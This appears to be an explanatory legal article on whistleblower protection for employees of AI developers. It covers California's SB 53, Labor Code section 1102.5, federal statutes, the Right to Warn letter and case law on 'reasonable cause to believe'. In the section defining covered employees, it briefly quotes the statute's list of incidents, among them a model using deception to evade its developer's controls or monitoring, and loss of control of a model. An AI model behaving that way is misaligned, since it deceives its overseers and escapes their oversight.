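# Whistleblower protections for employees of AI developers: the "reasonable cause to believe" standard and reporting to regulators

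## How whistleblower law works and what it missed at AI companies

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. A report that meets certain legal conditions is called a protected disclosure. Whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate for a protected disclosure, whether by dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm.

Many countries and American states have whistleblower laws, but no American law of this kind was written specifically for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) until September 2025, when California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first American law on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning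 the most advanced models. The act's whistleblower chapter takes most of its provisions from older statutes and departs from them mainly where they had failed AI employees.

### Why a worker needs a statute

Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning the employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law provides otherwise. By default, an engineer who is fired for warning a manager that a product is dangerous has no legal claim.

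Courts have created their own exception. Gantt notes on the labor-law site OnLabor that an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might win a suit for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. But the employee can sue only after losing the job, and must persuade a judge that a relevant public policy existed, usually by pointing to a law. Gantt argues that people won't come forward in large numbers unless they know beforehand that their employer may not fire them for it.

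A statute tries to supply that knowledge by writing the conditions down in advance. Whistleblower statutes differ a great deal in detail, but it helps to take them apart into the same six parts:

- *Person.* Whom does the law protect? It may be every employee, only those in certain jobs, or also contractors and people who have left.
- *Belief.* How sure must the worker be, and how good must the grounds be? Hardly any statute requires the worker to be right.
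- *Subject.* What must the report be about: a breach of any law, a breach of particular laws, or a danger that may be perfectly legal?
- *Recipient.* Who may receive it? A manager, a regulator, a legislator and a journalist are four different cases.
- *Contracts.* What happens to a confidentiality agreement that would forbid the report?
- *Remedy.* What can the worker recover if the employer retaliates anyway, and who has to prove what?

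However alarming a report is, a whistleblower statute protects it only if it meets that statute's requirements for who makes the report, what that person believes, what the report is about and who receives it.

### One report, five statutes

No general federal statute protects private employees who report dangers. Congress has legislated industry by industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of 25 laws, which it lists in *Statutes*. There are separate laws for railroads, pipelines, aviation, asbestos, drinking water, food safety and seamen, but none for AI.

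Suppose an engineer in California in 2024 works for an AI company whose shares aren't traded on any exchange. While testing an unreleased model, the engineer finds that it gives a novice real help in making a pathogen more dangerous. The company plans to release it anyway, which no law forbids. The engineer tells a manager and considers telling the government. What in this patchwork of laws protects the engineer's job?

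Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 act that followed the Enron accounting scandal, is one candidate. OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces its whistleblower rule, section 806, in full. The rule binds companies that have registered securities under the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under it, along with subsidiaries whose figures appear in their consolidated accounts. The engineer's employer falls into neither group. The section also binds contractors of such companies, so a private AI company that works for a listed one could fall within its text. The bigger obstacle is the subject of the report. Section 806 covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, of violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, and of violations of federal law on fraud against shareholders. A report that a model helps with a pathogen fits none of these categories. The rest of the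 section is generous to employees. A reasonable belief is enough, and a report to a supervisor counts as well as one to a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who wins gets the job back with back pay and interest, and no employment contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, rewards people whose information leads the SEC to impose penalties, and it forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. Most of the difficulty comes from its definition of a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a violation of the securities laws *to the SEC*. The Supreme Court read those words literally in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers had told senior management that his supervisor had removed internal financial controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley, and he alleged that the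 company fired him for it. Instead of using Sarbanes-Oxley's own procedure, which has a 180-day time limit, he sued under Dodd-Frank seven months later. SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* recounts that all nine justices ruled against him because he had never gone to the SEC. Somers and the federal government had argued that this reading would make protection depend on whether an employee happened to have also written to the SEC. Justice Ginsburg answered that Congress had wanted people to report to the SEC.

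The engineer falls outside the definition for two separate reasons. The information does not concern securities law, and even if it did, a report to a manager or a public health agency would not count. Working for a private company does not rule the engineer out, because the definition does not depend on whether the employer is listed.

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects workers across nearly the whole private economy who complain about safety. It covers good-faith complaints to the employer as well as complaints to federal, state and local agencies. However, the OSHA regulation that interprets it, *Complaints under or related to the Act*, limits it to conditions at the workplace and excludes complaints "touching only upon general public safety and health". If the company had checked the model's advice by culturing the pathogen in a badly ventilated laboratory,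 section 11(c) would have protected the engineer's complaint about the ventilation, but not a complaint about the danger to people outside the building.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. But as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, it covers only government employees. A scientist in a federal laboratory who reported a dangerous fault in an AI model might be protected, but the Act would not cover an engineer at the company who helped build it.

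State law comes closest to protecting the engineer. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, covers public and private employees in every industry. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the notice that the California Labor Commissioner's Office provides for employers to display, lists the acceptable recipients of a report: a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. The section also protects a worker whom the employer wrongly suspects of having reported something. As quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, it applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which matters for safety staff, whose job largely consists of telling their employer about problems.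 The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", a standard they can meet even if they turn out to be mistaken.

The engineer meets the requirements for the person reporting, their belief and the recipient, but not for the subject of the report. Section 1102.5 protects reports of a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, or of unsafe conditions in the employee's own workplace. In this example, there was no violation and the engineer's workplace was safe.

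A lawyer would still look for a broken law. Perhaps the company had told customers that the model refuses such requests, and the claim was false enough to breach consumer-protection law. If the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that, section 1102.5 would arguably apply. But the engineer's protection would then depend on the company's marketing. A company that had made no such claim would be free to fire an engineer who reported the same danger in the same model.

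### What a stock market listing changes

Some of this changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public, because section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley then protects its employees. The section now covers employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). It probably also covers employees of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, because it applies to subsidiaries whose figures go into the parent company's consolidated accounts. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). American employees of Google and Meta, whose shares have traded for many years, already had this protection in 2024.

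When an AI developer becomes a listed company, section 806 covers its employees, but the subjects they can report under its protection stay the same. Suppose a listed developer assures investors in a filing that its testing rules out serious biological assistance, and an engineer's results show otherwise. The engineer can report a possibly misleading statement to shareholders, and section 806 protects that report if it goes to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company has made no such statement and its silence misleads nobody, section 806 gives the engineer no more protection than it did in 2024. Listed companies tell investors a great deal about their risks, so employees have more statements to contradict. This is still an odd way to protect a warning about a pathogen, since the law covers the warning only because of the harm to shareholders.

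### The Right to Warn letter

AI employees had complained of this gap themselves. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

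The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, have to share very little of this information with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they argued, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Broad confidentiality agreements hindered employees from doing so, and OpenAI's exit agreements had just become the notorious example. The signatories also complained that existing whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, when no rule yet covered much of what worried them.

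They addressed their four requests to the companies, and did not call for legislation:

1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, nor punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits (in practice, shares).
2. It should set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
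3. It should support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns in public too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but held that without one, employees should keep the freedom to go to the public.

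The signatories were largely right about the law, at least in California, where none of the five statutes protects the engineer, and the most favorable one fails to do so because nothing illegal had happened. They overstated the point a little as a claim about whistleblower law in general, since protections for federal employees and New York's Labor Law 740 also cover some dangers to the public. Protection is usually restricted to reports of illegal conduct because a court can decide whether a company broke a rule, whereas competent engineers at the same company disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. A law that protected every such opinion would also protect many disclosures of trade secrets made on weak grounds.

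A legislature can close the gap in two ways. It can make some of the worrying conduct illegal, so that existing whistleblower statutes cover it. Or it can protect reports of danger even when the conduct is legal, and try to define the danger precisely enough for a court to apply. SB 53 does some of each.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's earlier attempt was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee opened by quoting the Right to Warn letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the "weak obligations" that the signatories had complained about. At that stage the bill would have applied to models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train, and would have required their developers to set up governance programs before training began. The legislature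 passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular bill but named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". SB 53 repeats that sentence in its legislative findings but leaves out third-party evaluations. The omission fits the rest of the act, which gives outside evaluators no protection against retaliation.

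Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which began as a whistleblower bill. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzed a version that consisted of protections for employees and a plan for a public computing cluster. The committee argued that most government bodies cannot evaluate these models without help from insiders, so if insiders are afraid to speak, nobody else is in a position to notice the problem. By September the bill also included broad transparency duties, and the California Legislature's floor analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a "very light-touch approach". Anthropic supported it, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber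 of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two main parts. One, in the Business and Professions Code, imposes transparency duties on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The duties are heavier for large frontier developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates took in over $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The act defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. A critical safety incident is an event such as a harmful loss of control over a model.

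| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish, and comply with, a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| New models | Publish basic facts on release, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
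| Models in use inside the company | No duty | Send summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to that office within 15 days of discovery; where death or serious injury is imminent, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about compliance with the framework |
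| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring |

Although SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, it gives AI companies legal duties they can violate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* rightly counts this as the act's major success. Since a breach of SB 53 is a breach of state law, any employee in California, whatever their job, can now report one under the older section 1102.5. Such breaches include failing to report an incident and ignoring a safety framework the company has published.

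The other half is the whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the transparency duties or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The chapter bars contracts that prevent such reports, lets employees sue, and requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

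The same engineer would be much better protected at a large frontier developer in 2026. If the company released the model even though its framework ruled out releasing one with these results, section 1102.5 would be enough to protect the engineer. If the framework permitted the release, there would be no violation, but the engineer could still be protected, because expert-level help in creating a biological weapon is on the list of catastrophic risks and someone whose job is to test for it would very likely be a covered employee. The engineer would still have to connect the finding to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A salesperson at the company who saw the same results would have only section 1102.5, and so would need a violation.

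SB 53 meets only part of what the signatories wanted in 2024. Its rule on contracts and its anonymous channel satisfy some of their first two requests, though the channel leads only to the company, whose officers and directors receive the reports every quarter. The law does not protect employees who speak to the public, since neither journalists nor independent organizations are among the recipients it covers.

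### Which companies count

All of the new protections depend on the employer being a frontier developer, and it is hard to tell which companies qualify. The Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only one large frontier developer, OpenAI.

That count is almost certainly out of date. xAI now has SpaceX as an affiliate, and SpaceX's revenue is far above $500 million, so xAI probably belongs among the large developers. Anthropic is also well above the threshold. A report carried by ArcaMax put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $47 billion by May 2026. Annualized revenue is a projection, while SB 53 uses calendar-year revenue, but even at the $9 billion rate, Anthropic would take in $750 million in a single month. Google and Meta exceed the threshold many times over.

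For these three companies the uncertainty is about computing power, which developers seldom publish. The threshold counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a developer is also covered if it has started a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The three companies' models have become so much more capable since January that it would be surprising if any of the companies were still below the threshold. But that is an outsider's inference, and an employee deciding whether to go to the Attorney General may have little more to go on, because SB 53 creates no register of the companies it covers. The drafters seem to have recognized this problem, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that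 a company falls within them.

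## Which workers are protected

Even at a company that is clearly a frontier developer, an employee's protection depends on their job and on whether the company has broken the law.

Any employee can still report a violation under section 1102.5, including a violation of SB 53. If a danger breaks no law, the new chapter protects only covered employees who report it. SB 53 also gives covered employees, but not their colleagues, notice of their rights and, at a large frontier developer, access to the anonymous internal channel.

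### A definition built on job duties

Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury, or damage to or loss of property;
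- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows;
- a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three involve harm that has already happened, but the list describes the employee's job, which is to deal with the *risk* of such incidents. Section 1107.1 separately determines what the employee may report, and it includes a catastrophic danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the act's passage, misread the text when it concluded that the act mostly protects employees only after the harm is done.

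The list also refers to foundation models in general, including those below the 10^26 threshold, so an evaluator who tests only a frontier developer's smaller models can be a covered employee.

### Five employees, two readings

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it describes two readings a court could adopt. On the broad reading, anyone with some responsibility for one of the listed risks qualifies. On the narrow reading, only members of the safety team qualify, or only those who work on catastrophic risk. Suppose a company can lawfully release a model, and five people at the company learn that the model gives expert-level help with a pathogen.

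A biosecurity evaluator qualifies on either reading, because testing for this danger is the job.

An information-security engineer, the Institute's own example, qualifies only on the broad reading. The list of critical safety incidents includes theft of model weights, so guarding the weights is a way of addressing the risk of such an incident. The Labor Code's definition helps the engineer because it includes harm to property, whereas the definition that governs companies' incident reports to the state requires a theft of weights to lead to death or injury. The chapter doesn't limit a qualifying engineer's reports to security matters, so they could also report the pathogen result.

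A pretraining researcher would usually fall outside the definition because they build models rather than assess them. But a researcher who filters virology papers out of the training data to limit what the model learns is arguably managing a listed risk.

Whether a product manager is protected depends on their part in the release decision. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model. On the broad reading, a product manager with a formal role in that review could claim to be managing the risk, but one who only plans features and prices could not.

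A recruiter who overhears two evaluators discussing the result is not covered on any reading, even if the conversation was clear. If the evaluators were instead discussing a plan to omit the result from a report that SB 53 requires, the recruiter would have a violation to report, and section 1102.5 would apply.

Both readings have some support. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, which favors the broad one. But the legislature replaced "employee" with a restricted class late in the process, and a court will want to give that change some effect. The duty to notify may help show whether a particular employee is covered. A developer can meet it by sending each covered employee a written notice every year, and anyone who receives one has good evidence that the company considers them covered. But the developer can put up a poster instead, which doesn't identify who is covered. Coverage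 also depends on the employee's job, so a developer that transfers an evaluator to other work may end their protection for later reports.

### How the class shrank

Early drafts protected far more people than the final act. The California Legislature's text of 27 March 2025 covered all of a developer's employees and corporate officers. It also covered contractors at any tier and unpaid advisors if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". The final act uses almost the same phrase to limit which employees are protected, with "responsible for" in place of "involved with".

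The July version of the bill still covered any employee, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It also barred developers from using contracts or policies to stop outside risk assessors or their staff from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. As the committee summarized it, this clause did not prohibit retaliation.

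The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, described protections for "employees and contractors". Three days later, amendments on the Assembly floor removed contractors and limited the protections to employees with the listed duties. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8.

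The narrower definition of "employee" was easy to miss. The California Legislature's next floor analysis listed the removal of contractors among the amendments but not this change, and its summary of the main provisions still referred to "an employee". The privacy committee's analysis gave the new definition on its eighth page. But in CalMatters' transcript of the committee's 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Wiener speaks of protecting "someone who's working at a AI lab", and nobody points out that many people who work at one would not qualify.

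The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". At the hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details. Billen's colleague Sunny Gandhi told the paper that if too many people had access to the protections, many more might use them unfairly against the companies, which were also worried about their trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI sees another advantage in protecting a small class, because people who handle these risks for a living are well placed to assess them and their reports should be better informed.

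Several early supporters of SB 53 were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, told the Public Press that covering the broadest possible class of workers always best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that workers at AI companies need a way to report safety problems whatever their role. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with the federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor.

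The trade-secrets argument is the weaker part of the case for narrowing the class of protected employees. The chapter protects reports only to government authorities and certain people inside the company, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law. Any employee could already take confidential information to the Attorney General to report a violation. Protecting more employees would have led to more reports to the same few recipients and none to the press.

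Misuse is a more serious worry, since an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to gain protection. But every whistleblower must have reasonable cause for their belief, which already screens out groundless reports. Limiting protection by job duties is a cruder safeguard because it excludes a pretraining researcher who may understand the model better than anyone on the safety team.

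### Contractors and outside evaluators

Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect only employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. That argument is much harder to make for someone who works for a separate evaluation organization, because they already have an employer.

The exclusion matters because developers frequently hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. SB 53 also encourages some public confidence in outside testing by requiring large frontier developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played in each release and to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

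Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an outside evaluator might discover that the developer reported results selectively, designed a test to understate the model's abilities, misled regulators, or released a system despite serious warnings. Some of this conduct would violate SB 53, so that law leaves out people who are likely to witness violations of it.

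Suppose an evaluation organization in California tests a model, the developer then publishes a false summary of the results, and one of the evaluators reports this to the Attorney General. Section 1102.5 arguably forbids the evaluator's employer from retaliating, because it protects reports of a violation of law without specifying that the employer must be the violator. But it doesn't stop the developer from cutting off the whole organization's access to its models, so an organization that depends on that access has a strong reason to keep its staff quiet. If the evaluator had instead reported a danger that wasn't illegal, neither law would have restrained the developer or the employer.

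### How other statutes reached outsiders

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids listed companies, and their contractors and subcontractors, from retaliating against "an employee". For years it was unclear whether this protected contractors' employees or only those of the listed company. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that contractors' employees are protected too. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds under contract. The funds were the public companies but had no employees, so the narrower reading would have protected nobody there. Three justices dissented, warning that such a broad reading would let a babysitter sue a parent who happened to work for a listed company.

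*Lawson* is only partly analogous to the evaluators' problem, though Gitau and colleagues regard it as directly analogous. Lawson and Zang were in dispute with their own employers, whereas an evaluator has at least as much to fear from the developer. Many evaluations are also done under unpaid partnerships, so an evaluator of a listed developer's models might have to argue that their organization is a "contractor". Even if that argument succeeded, section 806 would cover only reports of fraud and securities violations.

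The history of section 806 shows that a narrowly defined class can leave many workers unprotected. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the provision, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010.

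The False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the federal government, protects any "employee, contractor, or agent" from retaliation for trying to stop such fraud. A freelance red-teamer who revealed that a developer had lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract might qualify.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose adding anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would cover the evaluators, paid or unpaid, and avoid the babysitter problem because protection would depend on access to the system.

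### Former employees, visa holders and staff outside California

SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not mention former employees. Someone who is fired for reporting a danger can sue, or the ban on retaliation would be useless. It is less clear whether the chapter protects someone who resigns first and reports afterwards. The definition of a covered employee is in the present tense, and a person who has left is no longer responsible for assessing risks. The company can still retaliate, for example by suing them over a confidentiality agreement or discouraging other employers from hiring them. This situation is common; seven of the eleven OpenAI signatories of the Right to Warn letter had already left the company. Until a court decides this question, covered employees are safer if they report before they resign.

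Visa holders have the same rights under the chapter as anyone else, but they risk more by using them. Gitau and colleagues note that many workers at frontier AI companies hold H-1B, O-1, L-1 or similar visas, which tie their right to stay in the United States to an employer's sponsorship. Losing the job can mean uprooting a family and losing years of progress toward permanent residency. A court award is of limited use if it arrives after the worker has had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and grant work authorization and a stay of removal while a complaint is pending. California cannot grant work authorization or a stay of removal, because immigration status is a federal matter. A California court can at most order the company to keep employing the worker while the case continues.

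Protection can also depend on where an employee works. At the hearing, Wiener said that SB 53 applies to any company doing business in California, but this addresses the developer's duties, not which of its employees are protected. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Labor Code protects only employees whose employment contracts are under California law. The chapter mentions remote workers once, when it requires developers to send covered remote employees a periodic notice of their rights, and it does not address people who work in other states or countries. An evaluator in a San Francisco company's London office could therefore have no protection under California law for reporting a clear violation of SB 53.

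## How well founded the belief must be

A covered employee will usually warn of a danger before anyone knows how serious it is. The tests are incomplete, the company disputes what their results mean, and the harm may never occur. Whether the law protects the employee therefore depends heavily on how much evidence it requires them to have.

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a report "if the covered employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses" a danger or violation that the chapter covers. Courts usually split such a test into a subjective part and an objective part. The subjective part requires the employee to believe what they report, so an evaluator who makes up a result to embarrass a manager fails it. The objective part requires that a reasonable person with the same facts, training and experience could have believed it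 too. An evaluator who is honestly convinced that a model is dangerous because its answers have an unpleasant tone fails the objective part.

SB 53 is too recent to have much case law, but the same phrase appears in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, where California courts have interpreted it for decades. They also construe the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees, a rule the California Supreme Court repeated in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). In that case, a nightclub owner had fired a bartender who complained to him about unpaid wages. The lower court held that she had "disclosed" nothing, because the owner already knew he hadn't paid her. The Supreme Court ruled that a report can be a disclosure even if the recipient already knows its contents. By the same reasoning, an evaluator makes a disclosure when reporting a test result to a research director who has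 already read it.

### Honest mistakes

Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a company that supplied Boeing. He noticed that it was shipping parts that, by his account, had failed his team's inspections. He objected to supervisors and the company's president, and photocopied inspection reports as proof. In March 1991 the company closed the night shift and dismissed him, but kept some less experienced inspectors. It later argued that he had not proved any violation of law. The federal regulations he relied on bind manufacturers such as Boeing, and it was unclear whether they also applied to a supplier.

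In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a fired employee's claim proceed. The majority wrote that an employee need not prove an actual violation and that "reasonably based suspicions" are enough. Green had sued under the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, because section 1102.5 then covered only reports to government. The legislature extended the section to internal reports in 2013, and courts have since applied the *Green* standard to it.

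Courts have also not required employees to name the law they believe is being broken. Christopher Ross, a homicide prosecutor in Riverside County, found DNA results and another suspect's recorded admissions that pointed away from the man his office had charged. He repeatedly told his supervisors that they could not prove the case and should drop it. According to Midpage's *Ross v. Cnty. of Riverside*, the trial court found no protected disclosure, but the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the question should go to trial. Ross had never told his supervisors which law he thought the county was breaking, and as Beverly Hills Employment Law's *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019) notes, section 1102.5 did not require him to. Likewise, an evaluator who writes "we can't release this, look at the virology scores" does not have to cite section 1107.1.

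The employee also does not need every document. In *Siri v. Sutter Home Winery* (2019), a winery employee alleged that her employer had dismissed her for reporting unpaid use taxes, but she could not obtain its tax returns. According to JD Supra, the trial court ruled against her and the Court of Appeal revived the claim. Employees of AI developers are often in a similar position. A tester may know what a model can do without knowing what safeguards another team has planned for its release.

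In all three cases the employees were unsure of the facts, or of how the law applied to them. Manuel Contreras, by contrast, was wrong about the law. He drove forklifts at a produce company and discovered that colleagues doing similar work earned more. A deputy labor commissioner told him that the company might be breaking the law and referred him to California's Equal Pay Act. He printed the state's FAQ about the act and showed it to coworkers, and the company dismissed him. The act forbids pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras testified that his lower pay had nothing to do with any of them. A jury found for him, but the trial judge threw out the whistleblower part of the verdict.

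The Court of Appeal restored it in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce* in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to the law firm Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, the judges thought their own reading of the document was correct, but that a person without legal training could easily have misread it as Contreras did. National Law Review notes that Contreras had a tenth-grade education. The court said an employee can't rely on a law that doesn't exist and must point to some legal foundation for the suspicion. Within that limit, the jury generally decides whether the belief was reasonable.

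*Contreras* should help employees who report violations of SB 53, because the law is new and few of them will have studied it. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises certain tests "before deployment", and an engineer reports that the company skipped them before letting its own staff use a model. If a court later decides that "deployment" meant only public release, the engineer's mistake will have been an understandable one.

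### Policy disagreements and open questions

An employee's opinion that their AI company is moving too fast is not in itself a protected disclosure, because it contains no information about a violation or a specific danger. However, a report does not lose protection merely because its subject is also a matter of policy.

In the leading California case, a college employee, Pamela Mize-Kurzman, said that the Marin Community College District had retaliated against her for reports about hiring, grant money, student registrations and citizenship data. The trial judge told jurors that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters are not protected disclosures". The Court of Appeal held in 2012 that this instruction was an error and ordered a new trial. According to Midpage's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District*, the instruction came from a federal decision, *White v.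 Department of the Air Force* (2004), and would have excluded reports of statutory violations that also involved debatable policies.

SB 53 makes the distinction harder to apply, since a covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law. Releasing a model is a policy decision, and colleagues may disagree about whether a release is too dangerous. A sensible way to draw the line is to check whether the employee's statement contains information. "We should slow down" is only an opinion, but "We are about to release a model that took most of our novice testers through a dangerous protocol, and we have no filter for it" describes a specific danger, even though the speaker also thinks the company should slow down. Congress drew a similar line for federal employees in 2012, when it amended the Whistleblower Protection Act so that a complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure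 only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals wrongdoing or a danger that the act covers.

Another jury instruction could leave a cautious employee unprotected. Proskauer's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Cmty. Coll. Dist., 202 Cal. App. 4th 832 (2012)* reports that the court saw no error in telling jurors that "efforts to determine if a practice violates the law are not protected disclosures". An evaluator who asks a company lawyer whether it would be legal to leave a result out of a transparency report may not yet have made a protected disclosure. It would be safer to write that the result belongs in the report and that omitting it may violate SB 53. The rule is unfortunate because careful people ask first, and a company that wanted to silence them could act as soon as it heard the question.

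### Whether the employee must actually believe it

An employee's own testimony can defeat her claim on the subjective half of the test. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a county administrator claimed that her employer had punished her for complaining that her duties were beneath her grade. She argued that she had reasonably believed the assignment violated civil service rules. But when the county's lawyer asked her under oath whether that had been her understanding, she eventually answered, "I don't know." The California Court of Appeal treated this as an admission that she had held no such belief.

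That would have defeated her argument on the usual reading of section 1102.5, but the judges were not sure that reading was right. They reasoned that a person can have reasonable cause to believe something without believing it, and they pointed to a criminal statute on duress in which the legislature had required both reasonable cause to believe and actual belief. But they acknowledged that many decisions had treated the two phrases as equivalent, and that the California Supreme Court had once read "reasonable cause to believe" in a rule about psychotherapists as also requiring belief. They left the question open because the county had shown that it would have removed Vatalaro from the post anyway.

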